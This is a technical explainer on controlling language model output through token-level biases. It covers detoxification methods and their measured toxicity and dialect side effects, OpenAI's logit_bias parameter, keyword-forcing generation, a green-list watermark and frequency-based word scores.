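For the word filter, Gehman and colleagues used a public list of profanity and slurs. The software splits each listed word into tokens. During generation, if a token would complete a listed word, the software sets that token's logit to minus infinity.

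Vocabulary shifting replaces the list with a learned bias for every token in the vocabulary:

new logit(x) = logit(x) + β × w(x)

To find the values of w, the researchers trained on equal numbers of documents from the most toxic and the least toxic 2% of a web corpus. They left GPT-2's weights unchanged and learned two numbers per token, one for each kind of document, that improved its predictions. During generation, the software adds the number for non-toxic text, multiplied by β = 3, to each token's logit as a constant bias.

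The study also included two ways of training GPT-2 further. One used about 150,000 of the least toxic documents, and the other was conditional training with the labels "toxic" and "non-toxic".

| Method | Maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
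| Unsteered GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% | 18.0 |
| Word filter | 0.68 | 0.48 | 81% | 43% | – |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.70 | 0.46 | 80% | 39% | 19.0 |
| Training with labels | 0.73 | 0.49 | 84% | 44% | 18.9 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.57 | 0.37 | 59% | 23% | 18.6 |
| PPLM (10 continuations) | 0.52 | 0.32 | 49% | 17% | – |

The perplexity column shows how well each steered model predicts existing web text, so it doesn't measure how fluently the model writes. The word filter can't have a useful perplexity score, because a single banned word in the test text would make the score infinite.

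On non-toxic prompts, the word filter lowered the toxicity probability by only 5 percentage points, to 43%. Apart from unusual spellings of listed words, the remaining toxicity must come from continuations that scored as toxic without containing any listed word. The small reduction is more notable because, as Gehman and colleagues point out, classifiers such as Perspective rely too heavily on swear words and slurs, which should favour a method that removes exactly those words.

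Vocabulary shifting did slightly better on non-toxic prompts and raised perplexity only slightly. The researchers report toxicity only for β = 3, and a larger β might have reduced it more, so the test doesn't show how far a constant bias can lower toxicity.

PPLM's lead is partly due to generating fewer continuations. Because PPLM is so slow, Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 per prompt with it, on 10,000 prompts. By the formula above, 10 continuations per non-toxic prompt would give at least 20% for the word filter and at least 18% for vocabulary shifting. The actual figures would equal these minimums only if all prompts were equally risky. PPLM's 17% is still the lowest figure, but its true advantage over vocabulary shifting could be between 1 and 22 points. PPLM also ran on a larger version of GPT-2 and sampled from only the ten most likely tokens, which may itself have reduced toxicity.

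### Results for the discriminator-guided methods

Using GPT-2 Large, Liu and colleagues tested GeDi and DExperts on 10,000 randomly chosen non-toxic prompts and PPLM on 1,000. They generated 25 continuations per prompt with each method. For DExperts, they trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic. They used a larger model, GPT-2 XL, to measure the perplexity of the generated text, and measured diversity across the 25 continuations of each prompt.

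| Method | Maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 0.53 | 52% | 25.5 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.52 | 52% | 32.6 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.43 | 36% | 31.2 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.36 | 22% | 60.0 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.35 | 19% | 52.0 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
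| DExperts, small experts | 0.30 | 12% | 38.2 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.31 | 13% | 32.4 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

DExperts reduced toxicity the most and kept the variety of the unsteered model, with a moderate rise in perplexity. The version with only an anti-expert also reduced toxicity more than GeDi, but its text was less fluent and varied than the full method's. The same approach had failed to turn negative openings positive, but avoiding toxicity only requires steering away from unwanted text, so a model of that text can achieve much of the reduction by itself. Experts trained on only about 650 comments each reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level.

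Human raters saw a smaller difference than the automatic scores showed. In pairs of continuations, they rated DExperts as less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than the reverse. This is consistent with the automatic scores, because a toxicity probability of 52% can result from as few as 3% of individual continuations being toxic, so most randomly drawn pairs may contain nothing toxic.

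Krause and colleagues chose a harder set for their human test of GeDi, made up of 100 openings that weren't toxic but often led GPT-2 XL to write toxic text. With top-p sampling, annotators judged 49% of the unsteered continuations to be toxic, 30% of PPLM's and 16% of GeDi's. Fluency was about the same for all three, between 4.07 and 4.19 out of 5. With greedy decoding, GeDi and PPLM had nearly the same share of toxic continuations, at 27% and 28%.

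### Which scores can be compared

None of these studies directly compared a word list with GeDi or DExperts. A fourth study, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), used the same prompts with its own 1.4-billion-parameter model. The table lists the toxicity probabilities on non-toxic prompts.

| Study | Model | Continuations | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
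| Gehman and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 25 | 48% | Word filter 43%, vocabulary shifting 39%, further training 23% |
| Gehman and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | 10 | – | PPLM 17% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | 25 | 52% | PPLM 52%, further training 36%, GeDi 22%, DExperts 13% |
| Krause and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 10 | 25% | PPLM 15%, GeDi 4% |
| Welbl and colleagues | Own model | 25 | 44% | PPLM 25% |

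Only figures in the same row are directly comparable. The scores from Krause and colleagues differ from the others in more than the number of continuations. Fewer continuations should lower the score, but on toxic prompts their unsteered model reached 98% with 10 continuations, while GPT-2 Small reached 88% with 25.

The rows for GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large allow a cautious indirect comparison. Both use the same sampling method and the same number and length of continuations, and the GPT-2 Large prompts are a random sample of the GPT-2 Small prompts. The unsteered models also have almost the same scores. The word filter reduced the toxicity probability by a tenth and vocabulary shifting reduced it by a fifth, while GeDi more than halved it and DExperts reduced it by three quarters.

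Both rows include further training, so its results indicate how much a change of study alone can shift the outcome. Further training halved the toxicity probability in one study and cut it by less than a third in the other. This difference is considerable but too small to account for the gap between the word filter and DExperts.

It is unclear how well PPLM reduces toxicity. It had no measurable effect on GPT-2 Large but reduced toxicity by 43% on the model that Welbl and colleagues used. The difference could be due to the classifiers, since researchers had to train a new one for each model, or to PPLM's sensitivity to its settings.

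Perspective's scores may also favour discriminators. PPLM, GeDi and DExperts all learned from labelled comments released by Jigsaw, which also built Perspective. A discriminator may therefore have learned Perspective's particular tendencies as well as what is toxic.

### The two errors of a word list

A word list lets through harmful text that contains no listed word and blocks harmless text that contains one.

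A sentence can be toxic without containing any word that belongs on a ban list. The instructions that Welbl and colleagues gave their annotators include an example. "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses" is toxic, but "Poor people don't deserve to live in squalor" isn't. Penalising unpleasant words would penalise "squalor", which appears only in the harmless sentence.

Liu and colleagues illustrate DExperts with a similar case, the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The next word "her" would lead to violence against the woman, while "his" could lead to something harmless, such as the man picking up his coat. Banning "her" altogether isn't feasible, but a model trained on toxic comments gives it a higher probability here than a model trained on harmless ones, so DExperts can lower its probability in this sentence without affecting other sentences.

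The second error affects text such as quotations, educational material and news reports. An article on sexual health needs words that appear on many profanity lists, and someone who objects to an insult may have to repeat it. Some groups also use a former slur for themselves without offence. Welbl and colleagues found that their human annotators were unsure how to rate several of these cases, so it isn't always obvious whether text is toxic, even with the full context.

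Tokenization can make the second error worse. If a banned word is also the first token of a longer, harmless word, the filter blocks both. PPLM had a similar problem with "star" and "starfish".

A longer list of banned words lets less toxic text through but blocks more harmless text. Replacing the ban with a penalty has the opposite effect, and the penalty still applies equally to both kinds of text. A bias of −3 divides a word's odds by about 20, which lowers a probability of 99% to 83%, whether the context is a famous quotation or a stream of abuse.

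Developers also use word lists to clean training data, with the same limitations. C4, a large collection of web text, excludes pages that contained words from a list of insults, vulgar terms and slurs. Welbl and colleagues note that this also removed harmless uses of those words. Only 0.6% of the remaining documents score as toxic, compared with 4.3% of GPT-2's training data. Yet the model that Welbl and colleagues trained on C4 had a toxicity probability of 44% on non-toxic prompts, only slightly below GPT-2's 48%.

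### Automatic scores and human judgement

Perspective makes errors, and they matter more as the steering improves. Gehman and colleagues compared its labels with their own on 100 documents written by people and 100 texts written by GPT-2. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the human-written documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts.

Welbl and colleagues tested the scores under much stronger interventions. They trained new models on C4 after removing all documents above a chosen Perspective score. The strictest limit, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. They also filtered the output with a separate classifier that checks each continuation. The software tries up to four times to get one that the classifier rates as safe. This filter lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 44% to 5%, compared with 25% for PPLM. Combining strictly filtered training data, the output filter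 and PPLM lowered it to 1%.

At least three annotators then judged each of 300 continuations per version, with high-scoring texts deliberately overrepresented. On average, the human ratings fell along with the automatic ones, so the interventions reduced toxicity. But among texts that Perspective scored above 0.75, the annotators judged far fewer toxic than the scores implied. After the strongest interventions, they judged most of the texts that Perspective marked as probably toxic to be non-toxic.

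After steering, a high score from a toxicity classifier is weaker evidence that a text is toxic, partly because toxic texts are rarer. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 90 of them and 9 harmless texts, so about 9% of its alarms are false. If steering leaves only 5 toxic texts, it flags 4 or 5 of them and about 10 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of its alarms are false, even though its error rates haven't changed.

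Some of the false alarms look like the errors of a crude word list. Welbl and colleagues published seven high-scoring texts from a heavily filtered model, on subjects such as beer, truffle oil and bass lessons. Five contain a harmless word, such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", that shares its first four letters with an ethnic slur. Another describes a music program called "Idiot B+". The test's 20-token limit can cause similar errors by cutting a harmless word short so that the remaining letters spell an offensive one.

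Other false alarms involve the names of social groups. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all texts from the unfiltered model and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. After the strictest filtering of the training data, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring texts. One of the researchers read 50 such texts and considered 34% toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear. This is one person's reading of a small sample, but it suggests that lowering the score further would partly mean removing the word "gay" from harmless text.

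### What the model can no longer write about

A model can become less toxic by avoiding mention of whole groups of people. To test for this, researchers measure how well the steered model predicts existing text by or about these groups. If its perplexity on such text rises sharply, the model has become less likely to write similar text, even in a friendly context.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how further training, PPLM and GeDi changed GPT-2 Medium's perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African-American English, versions of the same tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and tweets that mention minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the White-Aligned English tweets and 4.3 on the tweets that mention minority identities. All three methods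 raised perplexity disproportionately on the African-American English tweets and the tweets that mention minority identities.

Unsteered GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. The ratio grew to about 400 as the researchers raised GeDi's control strength ω. They used a weak setting of 0.3 for their main comparison because the default of 30 produced almost infinite perplexities.

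Annotators also noticed the effect in generated text when they compared the steered models' continuations of 50 tweet openings in each dialect with those of unsteered GPT-2. All the methods produced less toxic text, but their continuations of African-American English were worse in topic, fluency and style than their continuations of White-Aligned English. The steered models tended to change the subject. Annotators preferred GeDi's text for topic relevance only half as often when the opening was in African-American English. Some of the general loss of quality comes from training on news comments and testing on tweets, but this doesn't explain why quality fell more for one dialect than the other.

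Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the labelled comments. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also attack minority groups, so the names of these groups appear unusually often in text correctly labelled as toxic. A discriminator learns both patterns and steers the language model away from the dialect and the names as well as the abuse.

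Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern when they filtered training data. The model trained on unfiltered data predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the one trained on filtered data was worse on text about women. The unfiltered model also predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group in the test, and filtering worsened predictions most for this group.

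The automatic scores also exaggerated the toxicity of continuations in African-American English. After the strictest filtering, the toxicity probability measured with Perspective was 22% when the openings were tweets in this dialect and 14% when they were in White-Aligned English. Human annotators rated 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect and found about the same low level of toxicity in both dialects.

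Perplexity can also miss this kind of harm. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts even the texts it dislikes with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) on a text of n tokens by at most

−(1/n) × log ε

Suppose a filter accepts only one in 100 million texts that mention women. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss per token rises by at most 0.18, even though the system would almost never write about women. A small rise in perplexity therefore doesn't show that coverage is intact, although a large rise is evidence of lost coverage.

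Neither study tested a word list, so we can only infer which of these harms it would share. A profanity list would also penalise a dialect whose speakers use some of the listed words without offence. It would suppress the names of minorities only if someone had put them on the list, and anyone can read the list and delete them. Vocabulary shifting is more likely to cause these harms, because it learned its biases from documents that Perspective had sorted. If Perspective treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity, vocabulary shifting probably penalises the word in every context. A discriminator can also steer the model away from text that contains no suspicious word but resembles the dialect or seems likely to lead to a group's name.

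A fixed rule for avoiding a subject can itself be offensive. Xu and colleagues mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### Newer models and the end of the common scorer

These results come from models from 2019 to 2021, and DExperts has worked better on some later models than on others. *UniDetox* (2025) compared several methods on OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, which date from 2022 and 2023. The UniDetox method uses GPT-2 XL to produce a small synthetic text and then trains other models on it. It reduced toxicity the most on all three models, without new settings for each, and its results varied less from model to model than those of DExperts.

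In the same study, putting a safety instruction in front of the prompt had a limited effect on OPT-6.7B, failed on the other models and made the text much less varied. Further training on ordinary text sampled from GPT-2 XL reduced toxicity somewhat, so part of the benefit of further training may depend little on how carefully researchers choose the text.

Perspective API will close after December 31, 2026, with no direct help in moving to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers will then be unable to score new word filters or discriminators in the same way as those in the tables above. To compare them, researchers will have to run the older methods again, or find their original texts, and score everything with another classifier that has its own errors. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure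 as a lesson for how researchers build their measuring tools.

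## Tasks in which the chosen words are the goal

Banning swear words did little to reduce toxicity because text is often toxic without them. Steering with a word-level bias is easier when the user wants particular words for their own sake. A developer may need a reply that is exactly "Yes" or "No", or a writer may need a story that contains five given words. A company may also want its model to favour arbitrary tokens so that a program can recognise the text later. In all these cases, software can check the result by looking at the tokens, without a classifier or human raters.

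### The logit_bias parameter

Developers can include a setting called logit_bias in requests to OpenAI's models, which maps token IDs to biases between −100 and 100. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, values between −1 and 1 should make a token somewhat less or more likely, −100 should ban it, and 100 should make the model choose it exclusively. A bias of 100 multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7 × 10⁴³, so even a token with a probability of one in a billion becomes practically certain, as long as no other token has the same bias.

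Between the extremes, developers have to experiment. In a help article, OpenAI describes a website for microwave recipes that should mention the word "microwave". With a bias of 1, the model often left the word out, and with 10 it used the word too often, so OpenAI settled on 5. The article gives no measurements, but 5 is close to the bias of 4 that worked best in Yang and Klein's test on GPT-2.

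To restrict a reply to "Yes" or "No", a developer raises both tokens by 100 and limits the reply to one token:

```
"logit_bias": {"ID of Yes": 100, "ID of No": 100},
"max_completion_tokens": 1
```

The limit is necessary because the bias applies at every step. Without it, the model would keep writing "Yes" and "No", since the token that ends a reply gets no bonus. The table uses invented first-token probabilities to show how the bias affects the answer to "Is a tomato a vegetable?"

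| First token | No bias | Bias of 5 on "Yes" and "No" | Bias of 100 on "Yes" and "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| No | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Technically | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| It | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| All others | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

"Yes" remains 1.5 times as likely as "No" in every column. A bias of 5 still lets through about 3% of other replies.

### One word, several tokens

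The setting works on tokens, and the same word can correspond to several of them. OpenAI's help article gives the example of "time", which is one token at the start of a text and another after a space. To stop the model from continuing "Once upon a" with "time", a developer has to ban both. Capitalised and plural forms usually have separate tokens.

Leaving out a variant spelling of an answer can reverse the result. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 10%, "yes" 30% and "No" 20%. An affirmative reply is twice as likely as "No", but a request that raises only "Yes" and "No", and raises them equally, produces "No" twice as often as "Yes".

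Words made of several tokens cause a different problem. *What is Logit Bias and how to use it*, a guide from the software company Vellum, bans the word "stupid", which is one token after a space but two tokens otherwise. The guide bans all three tokens, which also blocks every other word that uses either token of the pair. The word filter that Gehman and colleagues tested avoided most of this by banning a token only where it would complete a listed word. A fixed map of biases can't do that, because it doesn't depend on the previous token. To encourage a word of several tokens, some developers raise the probability of only the first token and rely on the model to finish the word, but the model may produce a different word that starts with the same token.

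Token numbers also differ between model families. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *High values in logit_bias in OpenAI chat completion endpoint params causes error* points out that GPT-3.5 Turbo needs numbers from the cl100k_base tokenizer. The sample request in OpenAI's help article is for GPT-3.5 Turbo but uses the older GPT-2 tokenizer's numbers for "time", so it would ban two unrelated tokens.

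### Which models still accept the setting

In November 2026, OpenAI's reference for its Chat Completions interface still documented logit_bias but recommended another interface for new projects. It also warned that support for settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature, top-p and log-probability settings when reasoning is on. It doesn't mention logit_bias, so it leaves unclear whether the GPT-6 models accept it.

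In July 2025, Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed logit_bias among the settings that reasoning models did not support. Microsoft's general reference still included it in March 2026, with the same range from −100 to 100. A user who tested the settings of the non-reasoning model gpt-5-chat-latest reported in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* that it accepted logit_bias.

One plausible reason for the restriction is that the bias would also affect the intermediate steps. A model that can write only "Yes" and "No" can't reason in words, and any reasoning would also count towards the token limit.

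Users who run a model on their own machines control the software that draws the tokens, so no provider can withdraw the setting. Cohen and colleagues, who learned a bias for every token in the vocabulary, experimented on models that can be run this way, such as Llama 3.1 8B.

Developers who only want a fixed format can now use Structured Outputs instead, a feature that the GPT-6 models support. The developer supplies a schema, and the software ensures that the reply matches it. For example, a schema can permit only "Yes" and "No", and the developer doesn't have to look up any token numbers. But a schema can't make a word slightly more likely, such as "microwave" in a recipe.

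### Keyword2Text: pushing until the word appears

A recipe needs the word "microwave" only a few times, but a constant bias keeps raising it after that. Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021), in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, proposed a method called Keyword2Text that stops raising a keyword once it has appeared. Until then, it also raises related words, so that the text can lead up to the keyword. For a keyword w and a candidate token x, the new score is

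log P(x | prefix) + λ × max(0, cos(x, w))

where cos is the cosine similarity between the GloVe vectors of the two words. The similarity is 1 for the keyword itself and close to 0 for unrelated words. With λ = 5, the keyword gets a bias of 5 and a word with a similarity of 0.6 gets a bias of 3. Words with a negative similarity keep their original score.

FUDGE also favours words that lead up to a listed word, but it needs a trained classifier, while Keyword2Text uses ready-made word vectors. However, these vectors give any two words the same similarity in every sentence, so Keyword2Text ignores context.

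If several keywords are missing, the software uses the similarity to the closest one. When Pascual and colleagues added up the similarities to all missing keywords instead, repeats made up 30% of the four-token sequences, compared with 3.5% with the closest keyword alone.

To guarantee that every keyword appears, the software increases λ as the text grows:

λₜ = λ₀ × exp( c × (t − tₙ) / (T − m − tₙ) )

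Here t is the current position, tₙ the position of the last keyword to appear, T the maximum length and m the number of missing keywords. With λ₀ = 5 and c = 2, for example, λ would reach 14 halfway to the deadline and 37 at the end. It drops back to 5 whenever a keyword appears. If only m tokens are left, the software writes the missing keywords one after another. It also prevents the model from ending the text early.

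The published value of c doesn't fit this formula well. Pascual and colleagues recommend any reasonably large value, such as 100. In a 90-token text with five keywords, c = 100 would raise λ from 5 to 16 after one token and to 171 after three, so the first keyword would appear almost immediately. But one published sample has ten words before the first keyword, so the software probably raised λ more slowly.

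### What the keywords cost

Pascual and colleagues first tested the method without the guarantee. GPT-2 Large had to write 90 tokens containing five unrelated keywords, with no opening text. One version raised the probability of the keywords only, much like a logit bias on each keyword that ends when the word appears. The other version also raised the probability of similar words.

| Raised words | λ | Keywords included | Perplexity | Repeated four-token sequences |
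|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6% | 34.6 | 2.4% |
| Keywords only | 5 | 4.4% | 34.5 | 3.7% |
| Keywords only | 10 | 52.0% | 46.7 | 7.2% |
| Keywords only | 20 | 84.4% | 225.9 | 33.0% |
| Keywords and similar words | 5 | 12.2% | 29.8 | 3.3% |
| Keywords and similar words | 10 | 72.6% | 44.8 | 8.7% |
| Keywords and similar words | 20 | 95.1% | 99.3 | 13.4% |

Raising the probability of words similar to the keyword, as well as the keyword itself, produced more keywords at every strength without higher perplexity. Part of the gain may come from how the researchers counted keywords. They accepted any word with the same stem, so "settled" would count as "settle". Only the version that raised similar words made these inflected forms more likely, because their vectors are usually similar to the keyword's.

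With the guarantee, every text contained all five keywords, but average perplexity rose to 58.4 at λ₀ = 5. Higher starting values made the text worse, with average perplexities between 70 and 310. For the remaining tests, Pascual and colleagues kept λ₀ = 5 and combined random sampling with a beam search that favoured texts with more keywords. This lowered perplexity to 21.2 but raised the share of repeated sequences from 3.5% to 13.4%.

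They then compared Keyword2Text with three other ways to write a short story around five keywords. Plan-and-Write plans a sequence of keywords before writing the story. CGMH starts from a text and repeatedly replaces, deletes or inserts words. The third is a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to continue a list of keywords with a matching story.

| Method | Keywords included | Perplexity | Repeated four-token sequences |
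|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Write | 96% | 33.9 | 25.7% |
| CGMH | 97% | 127.8 | 1.6% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 72% | 89.4 | 1.8% |
| Keyword2Text | 100% | 48.8 | 1.5% |

The 100% follows from the forcing rule, so the other two columns matter more. Keyword2Text was the only method that did well on both, though each figure comes from 20 stories. Thirty people also compared its stories with those of Plan-and-Write and CGMH, and chose Keyword2Text most often for fluency, consistency, creativity and overall quality. The three systems used different language models, so some of this preference may be due to Keyword2Text's use of GPT-2 Large.

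A test on ten news articles avoids that problem because it compared GPT-2 with and without Keyword2Text. Both versions received the first 30 words of a real article, and Keyword2Text also received the article's keywords. The unsteered texts contained none of those keywords. Raters found the two versions about equally fluent and natural. The paper's results section reports that Keyword2Text was significantly better in consistency and overall quality, but the conclusion reports no statistical difference.

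*A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) argues that a shift based on word similarity may be too rough and make the text less fluent. The perplexities at λ = 20 support this, but the news ratings don't support it for the recommended setting.

### A watermark made of logit biases

A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a program recognise machine-written text. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, create one by adding the same bias to a changing set of tokens. For each new token, the software goes through these steps:

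1. It computes a hash of the previous token, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token.
2. It uses the hash to start a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a share γ of all tokens.
3. It adds δ to the logit of every green token and draws the next token as usual.

The detector reconstructs the lists from the text and counts the green tokens. It needs the hash function and the random number generator but not the language model. In ordinary text, about a share γ of the tokens should be green by chance. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the detector computes

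z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In a published example with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the model wrote 36 tokens, of which 28 were green. The number expected by chance is 9, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so z is (28 − 9) / 2.6, or about 7.3 (the published value is 7.4). Kirchenbauer and colleagues count a z above 4 as a detection, and a z that high should occur by chance in about 3 of 100,000 texts.

A bias of 2 was too weak for Yang and Klein's fantasy words, but it is enough for the watermark because it raises the probability of a large part of the vocabulary at every step, and the detector adds up the evidence from all tokens. The green list changes with the previous token, so no word has a lasting advantage and the watermark doesn't push the text towards a topic.

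### Why predictable text is hard to mark

A watermark needs steps at which the model could reasonably choose any of several tokens. In an early version, Kirchenbauer and colleagues banned red tokens completely. Sixteen tokens were then enough for detection, but the model could no longer write "Obama" after "Barack" when "Obama" was red. If a bias is added to the green tokens instead, the model can still write a red word when it gives that word a high enough probability.

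The table shows what a bias of 2 does to the most likely word when half of the remaining probability belongs to green tokens.

| Original probability | If the word is red | If the word is green |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.96% | Over 99.99% |
| 99% | 96% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 68% | 94% |
| 50% | 19% | 64% |

When the model is almost certain of the next word, the bias changes almost nothing, so it neither harms the text nor leaves evidence of the watermark. When a word has a probability of 50%, the bias has a large effect, but the alternatives are often good too. Quality probably suffers most in between. A word with a probability of 90% is often the only suitable one, and if it is red, the biased model chooses another word in about a third of cases. A higher δ makes the watermark easier to detect but also makes these replacements more frequent.

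To predict how many green tokens a text will contain, Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a measure they call spike entropy. For next-token probabilities p and a constant κ, it is

S = Σ p / (1 + κp)

Spike entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and close to 1 when many tokens share it. For γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, κ is 0.76, and the expected number of green tokens is at least 0.88 × S × T, where S is the average spike entropy over the text and T is the number of tokens. If every token were certain, S would be 0.57 and the minimum would be half of all tokens, the same as chance.

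A model with 1.3 billion parameters generated about 500 news texts of 200 tokens each, with an average S of 0.807. The formula predicts at least 142 green tokens per text. The actual average was 159.5, and detection required about 128. The detector recognised 98.4% of the texts, including every text outside the quarter with the lowest entropy. Many of the texts it missed were passages the model had memorised and reproduced almost word for word.

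Program code has the same difficulty, because syntax often determines the next token. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) therefore counts only tokens at positions where the entropy exceeds a threshold. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tests that check whether a model has a watermark. These tests have to probe a choice the model is uncertain about, because a watermark cannot shift a near-certain choice.

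### What is still a proxy

The number of green tokens measures exactly what the bias did, but it is only a proxy for who wrote the text. If a person often repeats a pair of words whose second word is green, every repetition adds to the score. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also notes that the z-score is imprecise and produces more false alarms than expected.

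Keywords can appear in a text that isn't about them. One Keyword2Text sample had to include "guide", "jump", "eight", "row" and "settle". It is a coherent paragraph about rowing, but "row" appears only as part of "rowers", and "settle" only in the phrase "settle the question". In another sample, "string" appears in "a major string of high-profile cost-cutting measures". Both texts meet the requirement, but the second wouldn't suit a user who wanted a story about string.

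A forced "Yes" may not be the answer the model would have given. In the tomato example, suppose every reply beginning with "Technically" goes on to say that a tomato is not a vegetable. Without the bias, at least 53% of replies would then say no and 12% would begin with "Yes". With the bias, 60% say "Yes", because the software discards the longer replies without checking what they would have answered. A schema that permits only "Yes" and "No" can cause the same error if the model has to answer immediately. A developer can avoid this by letting the model write a full reply and extracting the answer afterwards, though this uses more tokens.

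## Word scores computed from labelled text

A developer who wants recipes to mention "microwave" knows which word's probability to raise, but the choice is harder for a property such as reading level, because no one can name the few words that make an article easy to read. Software can choose the words by counting which ones are unusually common in texts that people have labelled. Two experiments from January 2026 steered models with such counts and reached opposite conclusions. An, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* that their method, SWAI, controls text better than prompting, GeDi and DExperts. The other experiment used TinyLlama, a small open model, and found that steering with word statistics usually made the text worse.

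### Scoring a token

The simplest score is the difference between a word's frequency in two collections of text. *Classy words*, a notebook of formulas for this task, advises against it because it favours very frequent words. Dividing one frequency by the other favours rare words instead, since a word that occurs three times in one collection and never in the other gets an infinite ratio. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) developed scores that avoid both problems and used them to find the words that distinguish groups of speakers in the US Senate. SWAI's score closely follows this approach.

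Let c⁺ be a token's count in the texts that have the attribute and c⁻ its count in all the others, and let N⁺ and N⁻ be the sizes of the two collections in tokens. The software first adds a small number a to both counts. This number is 1% of the token's total count, with a minimum of 0.01, and A is the sum of these additions over the vocabulary. The score compares the token's odds in the two collections:

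s = log [(c⁺ + a) / (N⁺ + A − c⁺ − a)] − log [(c⁻ + a) / (N⁻ + A − c⁻ − a)]

The software then divides s by its approximate standard error, which is large for rare tokens:

z = s / √(1/(c⁺ + a) + 1/(c⁻ + a))

The table works through two invented tokens. The elementary texts contain 100,000 tokens, the other levels contain 200,000, and A is 4,000.

| | Common token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Count in elementary texts | 300 | 6 |
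| Count in other texts | 200 | 2 |
| Number added to each count (a) | 5 | 0.08 |
| Difference in log-odds (s) | 1.07 | 1.75 |
| Standard error | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Final score (z) | 11.9 | 2.2 |

The rare token has the stronger link to elementary text, but it gets the lower score because eight occurrences are weak evidence. A token that occurs in neither collection scores close to 0.

An and colleagues computed these scores from three datasets. OneStopEnglish contains news articles that teachers of English can use at three reading levels, with each article rewritten for every level. WikiPol contains online requests with ratings of how polite people found them. The third is RealToxicityPrompts. These tokens scored highest for reading level and politeness:

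| Label | Highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| Elementary | "people" (13.74), full stop (12.93), "very" (8.46), "they" (8.36), "million" (7.96) |
| Intermediate | "However" (3.02), "m" (2.87), "bn" (2.62), "mainly" (2.11), "charge" (1.98) |
| Advanced | "being" (6.86), "as" (6.65), "by" (6.12), "out" (5.76), comma (5.60) |
| Polite | "Thanks" (11.89), "help" (10.29), "for" (9.31), "please" (8.69), "you" (8.20) |
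| Neutral | "<" (5.08), "url" (4.71), "has" (4.21), ">," (3.91), ">" (3.59) |
| Impolite | "why" (10.07), "Why" (8.59), "'t" (7.29), "Why" without a space before it (7.11), "not" (6.09) |

Few people would think to include a full stop in a list of easy words, but it may matter more than any of the words, because raising its probability makes a model write shorter sentences. PPLM's lists of common words could not shorten sentences this way, and its sentences grew longer.

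Some high scores reflect peculiarities of the source text rather than the attribute. "Million" scores as elementary probably because the simplified articles spell out amounts that other versions abbreviate to "m" and "bn". The top tokens for neutral requests come from a placeholder for web links. "Revert" and "edit" score as impolite mainly because of disputes between Wikipedia editors.

The intermediate list has little meaningful content. Among thousands of tokens, chance alone would give a few a score near 3, and words such as "celebrate" and "corner" appear early in the list. One would expect this because the intermediate level is defined by its position between two others.

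### From scores to a bias

At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and ranks them by z. It adds δ = 1.5 to the logits of the top half and leaves the other logits unchanged. The size of z therefore matters only for ranking the tokens. A bias of 1.5 multiplies a token's odds by about 4.5.

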